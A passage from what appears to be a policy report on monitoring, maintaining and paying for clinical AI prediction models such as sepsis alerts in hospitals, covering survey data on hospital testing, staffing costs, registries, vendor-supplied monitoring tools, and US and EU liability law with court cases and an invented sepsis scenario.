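| Repairs fail or the alert brings no benefit | Retire the model | Stewardship committee |

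Recalibration needs the most care, because it can look routine. VUMC News reports that updating models on a fixed schedule is inefficient and sometimes harmful. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis and only 10% develop it. Halving the predicted risks is right if the model is overestimating, but if early treatment is preventing half of the cases, the change could push those patients below the alert threshold and stop the treatment protecting them. The owner should therefore ask whether clinicians have been acting on the alerts before approving the change.

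The Digital Medicine Society recommends a named steward for each model, a board drawn from clinical, data, IT and safety leadership, and a sequence for pausing, recalibrating and retiring models. In the Canadian imaging programme, a model that breaches the fairness limits goes back to silent mode for testing, and the hospital returns to the previous version if the problem persists. With a rented language model, the previous version may no longer exist, so the hospital needs another way to do the work.

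A hospital also needs a fallback for when a sepsis alert is switched off. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe output can remove a safeguard, and they want teams to test the fallback before release. If nurses are going to screen patients by hand while the alert is off, someone should check beforehand that the night shift has enough nurses and that they know what to do.

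Pausing a model should require less seniority than restarting it. A deputy who finds at two in the morning that every lactate result is missing can't wait days for a committee to meet. An unnecessary pause may mean that some patients miss an early warning, but the hospital can correct the mistake the next day. Restarting is less urgent, and the person who approves it should first see evidence that the repair worked. The hospital should also tell deputies that it won't punish them for a reasonable pause that turns out to be unnecessary, because fear of punishment may make them delay.

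## Whether hospitals have the means to do the work

Monitoring rules depend on the hospital having someone who can calculate a positive predictive value and a deputy who will answer the phone at two in the morning. A small hospital may have neither. If it still signs an agreement to check its sepsis model every quarter, its patients could be worse off than with no agreement, because the developer and the clinicians will believe someone is checking. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* advises organisations not to make a clinician accountable without giving her the means to carry out that duty, and the same advice applies to anyone who makes a hospital accountable.

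*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks call for maintenance and monitoring.

### What hospitals say they test

The best national figures come from an American Hospital Association survey of US hospitals. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 responses in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that makes their record system. Among hospitals with models, 61% tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or built their own models.

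*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of hospitals with models had tested at least a few of them for accuracy in 2023. The 61% figure appears to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so some of the other 39% probably tested a few. On that stricter measure, the paper reports that accuracy testing rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and bias testing from 44% to 57%. The 2024 survey was also the first to include questions about monitoring after launch.

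| Hospitals in 2024 | Use predictive models | Test most or all for accuracy | Test most or all for bias | Monitor most or all after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The last three columns count only hospitals that use models. In 2023, 44% of independent hospitals tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 66% of system members. The share of independent hospitals doing so then fell to 41%, a drop small enough to be chance, while the share of system members rose by ten points over the same period.

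Hospitals also tend to do either all of these checks or none. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 47% of hospitals with models did all three for most of their models, 33% did none, and about a fifth did one or two. This pattern would make sense if the main obstacle is the lack of an analyst, because an analyst who has already matched scores to outcomes can compare groups of patients with little extra work.

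These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied, and they described their own practice. The survey question also covers testing with data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can truthfully answer yes if its parent system tested the model only at the main hospital. That test may be a poor guide to how the model performs at the small hospital, just as Sepsis Watch's results at Summa Health's main emergency department were a poor guide to how many septic patients it would miss at Green. Among for-profit hospitals, 83% reported testing for accuracy and 83% for bias, which may mean that a few large chains gave one answer for all their hospitals.

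The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, yet 18% of respondents couldn't say whether anyone monitored the models after launch. Three-quarters of hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, and 38% named four or five, so the uncertainty isn't usually due to a failure to name anyone.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that used models to predict inpatient risk were more likely to report local testing than those that used models for outpatient follow-up. The care-management score that underestimated Black patients' needs was an outpatient follow-up model.

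### What small hospitals do instead

The gap in testing is less alarming than it looks because most independent hospitals don't use predictive models. About 22% of all independent hospitals use models and don't test most of them for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members. An independent hospital with no sepsis alert loses the benefit of a good one, but its nurses can still screen patients by hand, and nobody there takes the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is well.

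Small hospitals risk catching up on buying models before they catch up on testing them. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) calls predictive AI "table stakes" and warns executives of rising competitive pressure. If independent hospitals used models as often as hospitals in health systems do but tested them no more than now, about half would be running models they mostly hadn't tested.

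Small hospitals that use models tend to get them from their electronic health record vendor. Among critical access hospitals with models, 90% had some from that vendor and 36% had some from another. A hospital that relies on its record vendor will often have only the developer's own figures for judging a model's accuracy.

Generative AI is reaching small hospitals faster than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, most commonly to write notes from recorded visits. The share using generative tools built into the record system rose from 32% to 61% in a year. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive models, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant.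 The study covers which tools hospitals use and who made them, but not whether hospitals test them. The 2024 survey is not encouraging, because 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks on most of their predictive models were already using generative AI, whose output is harder to check.

### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments and concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the software after launch.

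That conclusion goes further than the finding, because a hospital can do work that its researchers never write up, and papers about clinical AI leave out a great deal. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* found that 32 of 50 studies reported only technical measures, with nothing on how the software fitted into clinical work or whether clinicians used it. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of how projects involve clinical staff, describes the reporting as inconsistent and often selective.

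Twelve studies is also a very small sample. Suppose half of all deployments had formal clinician oversight, but only one in five of the papers about those deployments mentioned it. Then one paper in ten would describe such oversight, and a review of 12 papers would still have a 28% chance of finding none that did.

Some hospitals keep clinicians involved. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) presents a system that combines live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring and cost tracking. It also describes working examples of such governance as rare, and cites an 8,527-visit trial of note-writing software that measured clinicians' time and burnout but not the notes' accuracy or completeness.

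The survey gives a better idea of how often hospitals don't do this work. In 2024, 42% of hospitals with models either didn't monitor most of them after launch or couldn't say whether they did. The other 58% may still have lacked the kind of oversight the review looked for, since an analyst can monitor a dashboard without asking nurses whether the alerts make sense. Journals could resolve much of this uncertainty by requiring every deployment paper to state who oversees the model after launch.

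### What the work costs

Routine checks can take little staff time. When nothing is wrong, Mayo Clinic's team spends five to ten minutes, twice a week, on the dashboard for its palliative care model, or between 9 and 17 hours a year. At that rate, checking 50 models would take one person less than half of each working week.

But Mayo had to build the dashboard first, and those minutes don't include repairing faults or measuring accuracy against what happened to patients. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* lists what a health system needs staff to do, including making data from different sources consistent, testing the model at each site, reviewing drift and recalibrating. The work also takes clinicians' time. Mass General Brigham checked 35 charts to test its sepsis query, which would take a doctor about nine hours at 15 minutes a chart.

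Much of this cost is the same however many patients a hospital has. Suppose an analyst costs $150,000 a year and spends a tenth of her time on one sepsis model. That work costs the hospital $15,000 a year. A hospital with 50 septic patients a month would pay $25 per septic patient. The two critical access hospitals in Mass General Brigham's study averaged about nine septic patients a month each, so each would pay about $135 per septic patient. Each would also get a much less certain estimate of how well the model works, because it has so few alerts to count.

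Hospitals may spend little on this work. Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, a market research firm's press release, puts governance at a single-digit percentage of budgets even at large medical centres. That is weak evidence of neglect, because what a percentage buys depends on the size of the budget. At a large centre spending $10 million a year on AI, 5% would pay for three of these analysts, while at a small hospital spending $200,000 it would pay for one analyst for about three and a half weeks.

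### Sharing an analyst

A critical access hospital can't hire an analyst for a tenth of her time, but ten of them could share one. If they all used the same record system, she could write most of the sepsis query once. Pooling their data would also help her notice a bad update sooner. She needs 95 septic patients to detect a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 40%, which would take one of these hospitals ten months and all ten together about one month.

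The survey partly supports sharing, since hospitals that belong to a system test far more than independent hospitals do. They also tend to be larger and richer, so membership may explain only part of the gap. An independent hospital that rents its record system from a larger neighbour could pay the neighbour to test the model on the independent hospital's patients too. The contract should set a deadline for reporting the results, because a busy analyst will look at her own employer's wards first.

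Regional and national networks could do the same for hospitals with no such neighbour. Richwine and colleagues point to the Health AI Partnership, which has a network of practice sites, and suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program "may provide a pathway" for rural hospitals to build these skills. They give no results from either, so the benefit is still only a hope. Nong and colleagues recommend technical support, assessment tools and educational resources. For a hospital with no analyst, technical support is much more useful than the other two, because someone has to find time to use a tool or apply a lesson.

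### Registries

A registry would collect results from many hospitals in a common format, so that a hospital could compare its model's performance with that of the same model elsewhere. The American College of Radiology has one for imaging software. Radiology is a good place to start because a radiologist usually reports on the scan anyway, so the registry can compare the software's output with that report within days. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologist may have seen the software's output first.

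Sepsis would be harder because hospitals would have to agree on a definition, on whether to count stays or hours, and on when to stop counting predictions. It would probably still be worth doing. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did much better in some external tests than in others, and buyers could have seen the variation in a registry long before researchers had published enough separate studies to reveal it.

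*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, proposes registry-based monitoring, and two of the national frameworks covered by *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* propose a national safety-monitoring system. These proposals are not evidence that registries work for prediction models. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations, and that privacy, technical and organisational problems also hinder it. A voluntary registry would also mostly attract hospitals that already test their models, so its averages could look reassuring because they left out the untested ones.

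### When the developer supplies the test

The cheapest way for a small hospital to monitor a model may be to use software from the model's developer. The developer already knows the model's inputs and can write the software once for all its customers, and the hospital doesn't have to move any records. Epic has offered customers a tool for checking its sepsis model since at least 2021.

Among hospitals with models, 80% of those using Epic, the leading record vendor, reported testing most of their models for accuracy in 2024, compared with 52% of those using other vendors. The tool may have helped, but Epic's customers may be larger and richer. The gap grew from 16 points in 2023 to 28 in 2024, which is hard to attribute to a tool that already existed.

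The developer would have a clear conflict of interest, because it would be supplying the test of its own product. It could get a good result without falsifying anything. At Michigan, version 1 of Epic's model looked excellent when Kamran and colleagues counted predictions over the whole stay, but useless when they counted only those up to the first sign of treatment. Whoever chooses the default setting in the monitoring software can therefore choose between those two results, and a hospital without an analyst will almost certainly keep the default.

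This conflict of interest is a reason for hospitals to control the software rather than refuse it. A hospital could insist on seeing how the tool defines sepsis and when it stops counting, and on being able to change both. The hospital should also be able to export every score with its timestamp, so that a university or a neighbouring hospital can repeat the calculation once a year. Hospitals that build their own models have a similar conflict, so they should also let someone outside the team check the results.

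### Paying for the work

The Joint Commission began offering certification in June 2026, according to HIT Consultant, but certification doesn't provide money for an analyst. Medicare could provide it. Everson and colleagues count 4,376 general hospitals outside the federal system, of which about 30%, or roughly 1,300, are critical access hospitals. Paying each critical access hospital the $15,000 in the example above would cost about $20 million a year for one model per hospital. The real cost could easily be several times that, but it would still be small for a national health programme.

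The federal government has paid hospitals to change their software before, with large incentives that supported the spread of electronic records between 2011 and 2014. A decade later, critical access hospitals had the records but were struggling to keep up with more advanced functions, according to a study that Richwine and colleagues cite. Money for buying a system evidently didn't give them the staff to make full use of it, and a grant for buying monitoring software could have the same result.

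A better payment would depend on the hospital doing the work. Each quarter the hospital might submit the number of patients the model flagged, how many of them had sepsis, and how many septic patients the model missed. Medicare shouldn't pay more for better figures, because that would tempt hospitals to choose the most flattering definition of sepsis. Medicare could also let several hospitals submit together, so that the money goes towards a shared analyst.

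## Who bears the cost when a patient is harmed

A hospital that can't afford an analyst may still face legal costs when a patient is harmed. American courts mostly apply ordinary injury law to clinical AI, and that law varies by state. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that the patient must show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. There are three main kinds of claim, and a patient can bring all of them at once.

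| Claim | What the patient must show | Where software makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, against the clinician | The clinician did worse than a reasonable colleague would have, and this caused the injury | A model can suit most patients and fail a few, so the clinician may have had no reason to distrust it for this one |
| Negligence, against the hospital | The hospital was careless in choosing, setting up or maintaining the software, and this caused the injury | Courts have said little about how thoroughly a hospital must test a model |
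| Product liability, against the developer | The software had a specific design defect or lacked a proper warning, and this caused the injury; in most states, also that a safer design was reasonably possible | Courts often hesitate to call software a product, and outsiders can rarely see why a model gave a low score |

Federal law can also block state claims about certain devices that the FDA has reviewed.

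The legal standard for clinicians is shifting. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. According to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025), the restatement relies less on what doctors customarily do and more on what would be reasonable. If a doctor ignored an alert, showing that everyone on the ward ignored such alerts could therefore be a weaker defense.

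### The Alabama heart-screening case

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic licensed a screening programme from a Texas company, HeartWise. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests, and HeartWise staff entered the measurements into software that marked each result normal or abnormal.

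The report put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in September that he was healthy. He collapsed and died on October 5, and an autopsy found a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. In May 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

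| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Revived | There was enough evidence that its website had helped persuade him to go |
| Fraud, against the clinic | Rejected | He had already come for the tests when he saw the advertising in its waiting room |
| Negligence, against HeartWise | Rejected | Several reasons, of which the licence was one |

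People usually cite the HeartWise case for the last row. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* says that HeartWise owed no duty over interpretation and diagnosis because its licence left those to the clinic, and the licence did give the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". But the Alabama Supreme Court also said that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software. The patient's widow had alleged no error in either and had no evidence of one. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but her complaint hadn't alleged this and her experts hadn't testified to it. Her own cardiologist blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme built for people in their fifties. Her claims were about medical care, and she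 conceded that the state's malpractice act didn't apply to HeartWise.

A patient who could prove that a developer's software was inaccurate might therefore get further, even if the same licence applied. The decision also gives clinicians less guidance than one might expect. The court revived the malpractice claim on the procedural ground alone, although Mello and Guha describe it as going ahead on the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the report. The court didn't decide whether the doctors were negligent or whether HeartWise had defrauded anyone.

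### An order that took effect 17 hours late

The developer did worse in the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea, had his gallbladder removed at a Virginia hospital. At 4:34 that afternoon, his surgeon used Cerner's record software to order continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen. She chose "once" from a menu, and the start time defaulted to 10:00 the next morning. The hospital had set that default to suit its pharmacy.

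The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. The real start time appeared only in a list of 30 orders, which the surgeon could approve together without scrolling through the details. At about 10:30 the next morning she found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

The hospital and the surgeon's employer settled. Taylor's grandmother also sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner, partly because most of the alleged defects seemed to come from the hospital's own choices. The Fourth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one and sent the case back for trial. Cerner had built the misleading display into the software, and the hospital couldn't change it. The family's experts had identified specific features and the usability standards they failed to meet. Cerner's federal certification didn't defeat the claim. The family also didn't have to rule out other causes, such as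 the nurses' failure to check Taylor's vital signs at 9:00, because under Virginia law an injury can have several causes.

The ruling isn't binding precedent, and it means only that a jury could have found against Cerner. It also leaves open whether the software was a product, since nobody seems to have disputed that it was, as Boranian (2022) points out on a blog for defence lawyers.

Taylor's family could identify a specific fault, but Sampson's widow couldn't. Mello and Guha found that this difference often matters. They reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them outside health care. Patients struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not how or why. Jurors can see that a screen shows the wrong time, but they can't see why 66 inputs added up to a score of 19. The decided cases are also an incomplete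 record, because settlements like the Virginia hospital's usually leave no ruling to study.

Recent rulings on AI mostly concern chatbots. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe a decision that treated the chatbot Character.AI as a product, in a lawsuit by a mother who blames its design for her son's death. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a pending lawsuit that makes product liability claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT. These cases may make courts more willing to treat software as a product, but unlike clinical AI vendors, the chatbot companies had no doctor between their product and its user to blame. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that no documented American malpractice case had yet centred on AI.

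### Contracts and insurance

A contract between a hospital and a developer settles which of them finally pays. The patient hasn't signed it and can generally still sue either one, although *Sampson* shows that a licence can influence what a court thinks the developer owes the patient.

Disclaimers usually describe the software as an aid to the clinician's judgement. Indemnity clauses can divide the cost, and Mello and Guha suggest that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. This division can leave it unclear who pays for a missed sepsis case. If a septic patient scores 19 and the alert threshold is 25, the hospital will blame the low score and the developer will blame the high threshold. The contract therefore needs to specify who chooses the threshold and who tests it.

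A liability cap can undo an indemnity. Suppose a family settles for $3 million and the contract makes the developer responsible for 60% of it, or $1.8 million. If another clause caps the developer's liability at one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital pays the remaining $2.8 million. A hospital could ask for a higher cap, or none, for injuries to patients. It should also require the developer to carry enough insurance, because a bankrupt start-up could pay very little of what it owes.

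In 2024 Mello and Guha thought hospitals had strong bargaining power because many developers wanted their business and their data. They advised hospitals to ask developers for details of how they had validated the model and how the hospital should audit it. This is good advice, but if a hospital promises in the contract to audit the model and then doesn't, it gives the developer a defence.

Bargaining with the largest AI companies looks harder. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson of CHAI described a "standoff" between health systems and those companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that, for now, the provider is liable in most states. But he saw a sign that technology companies may accept some of the liability in the fact that Doctronic, the company renewing prescriptions in Utah, has bought malpractice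 insurance.

Malpractice insurers have been cautious about AI. Srivastava told Medical Economics that her company had no exclusion for AI, but that some insurers were adding riders for practices that rely heavily on it. These riders often limit cover to uses the FDA has approved and exclude experimental features. A hospital could unexpectedly find itself without cover if it built its own sepsis model, or if it bought a model without asking whether the FDA had reviewed it. European insurers sometimes set lower limits or higher deductibles for tools that nobody has validated, so failing to test a tool locally could cost a hospital there money even before a patient sues.

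### A sepsis threshold nobody tested

An invented case shows how the claims fit together. A hospital switches on a sepsis model at a threshold of 25, the developer's suggested starting point, without a silent run, which would have shown that the model catches 40% of the hospital's septic patients at 25 and 60% at 14. A 61-year-old woman comes in one evening with a mild fever and back pain. Her score reaches 19 at ten o'clock, so no alert fires. The physician diagnoses a strained muscle and a virus and keeps her in overnight. A nurse recognises sepsis at six in the morning, and the woman dies two days later.

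**The physician.** The family's expert will say that a reasonable doctor would have ordered a lactate test whatever the software did. The physician will reply that the signs were ambiguous, and the lack of an alert may help her with a jury. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated trials of radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. A sepsis model that sends no alert can look like it agrees with the physician, even if the real cause is a badly chosen threshold. The mock trials suggest that jurors can hold a machine diagnosis against a doctor, although David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics that people are very sceptical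 of such diagnoses.

The family will argue that a careful hospital would have tested the threshold. Malcom reported that research published in 2023 had shown a widely used sepsis model performing differently from one hospital to another, so the hospital can't easily claim that it couldn't have foreseen the risk. In the 2024 national survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive models said they tested most or all of them for accuracy. A small independent hospital could answer that only 41% of its peers did, and that it had followed the developer's suggestion.

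The hospital would be in a worse position if it had dropped an older safeguard. In Mello's teaching case in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, nurses had screened every patient for sepsis at the start of each shift before their hospital introduced an AI alert. If this hospital had stopped similar checks without testing what replaced them, the family's case would be easy to explain to a jury.

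Causation is the hospital's best defence. The family normally has to show that an alert would more likely than not have saved the woman. At San Diego, the sepsis alert appeared to save about one septic patient in 50. A hospital with 600 septic patients a year could therefore lose about 11 who would have survived with a working alert. No family could prove from those figures alone that their relative was one of them. This woman's family has a better case than most, because the delay was eight hours and an expert can testify about her condition at ten o'clock. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival.

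The family will say that the developer suggested an unsafe threshold or failed to warn hospitals to test it. The developer will point out that it left the final number to the hospital. In *Lowe*, the hospital's own setting didn't defeat the claim, because Cerner had created the misleading screen. Here the family would need to show a similar fault that the hospital couldn't correct. They could propose a safer design, such as software that won't go live until the hospital has seen how many patients it would miss. A jury can grasp that more easily than a proposal for better training data. If the developer did warn hospitals to test locally, that warning becomes evidence against the hospital.

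Monitoring records could help or hurt the hospital. Suppose it tested the model, found that a threshold of 14 would flag one visit in five, and chose 25 because its nurses couldn't answer that many alerts. A record of that decision would give the hospital a respectable defence, but it would also prove the hospital knew the higher threshold would miss more patients. The most damaging record would be a quarterly report showing 40% sensitivity, sent to a head nurse who never replied.

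Even if a hospital avoids measuring a model's performance for fear of legal exposure, the family's expert can run the missing test from stored scores and outcomes, and the hospital would then have no record of any reason for its choice. Alaap Shah, a health care lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), said, "Self-governance matters because defensibility matters." Records can protect clinicians too. In the simulated trials, fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning the AI's error rate. Similarly, a report showing that three in four alerts were false could help defend a doctor who dismissed a correct one.

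### The European Union's new product liability rules

The family's claim against the developer would be easier under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI. The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, as Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) explain in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. The family would still have to prove the defect and its link to the death, but they would have new rights of access to evidence and could benefit from presumptions of defect or causation, which the developer could try to rebut (Hogan Lovells, *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*). These rules address the problem that Mello and Guha found in American cases, where patients couldn't see inside the software.

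The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A sepsis model sold in 2024 and substantially updated in 2027 could therefore expose its developer to a new kind of claim. This gives developers a reason to test updates carefully, but also to delay them.

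Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many started late. By July, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and another twelve countries, including Germany and Italy, had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A directive doesn't generally bind private companies until a country adopts it, so two families harmed by the same model in different countries could have different rights for a while. Northern Ireland is outside the EU but has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

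The directive is of little use against a hospital that set a sound model's threshold badly, because the claim concerns the hospital's conduct, not a defective product. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. Lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).
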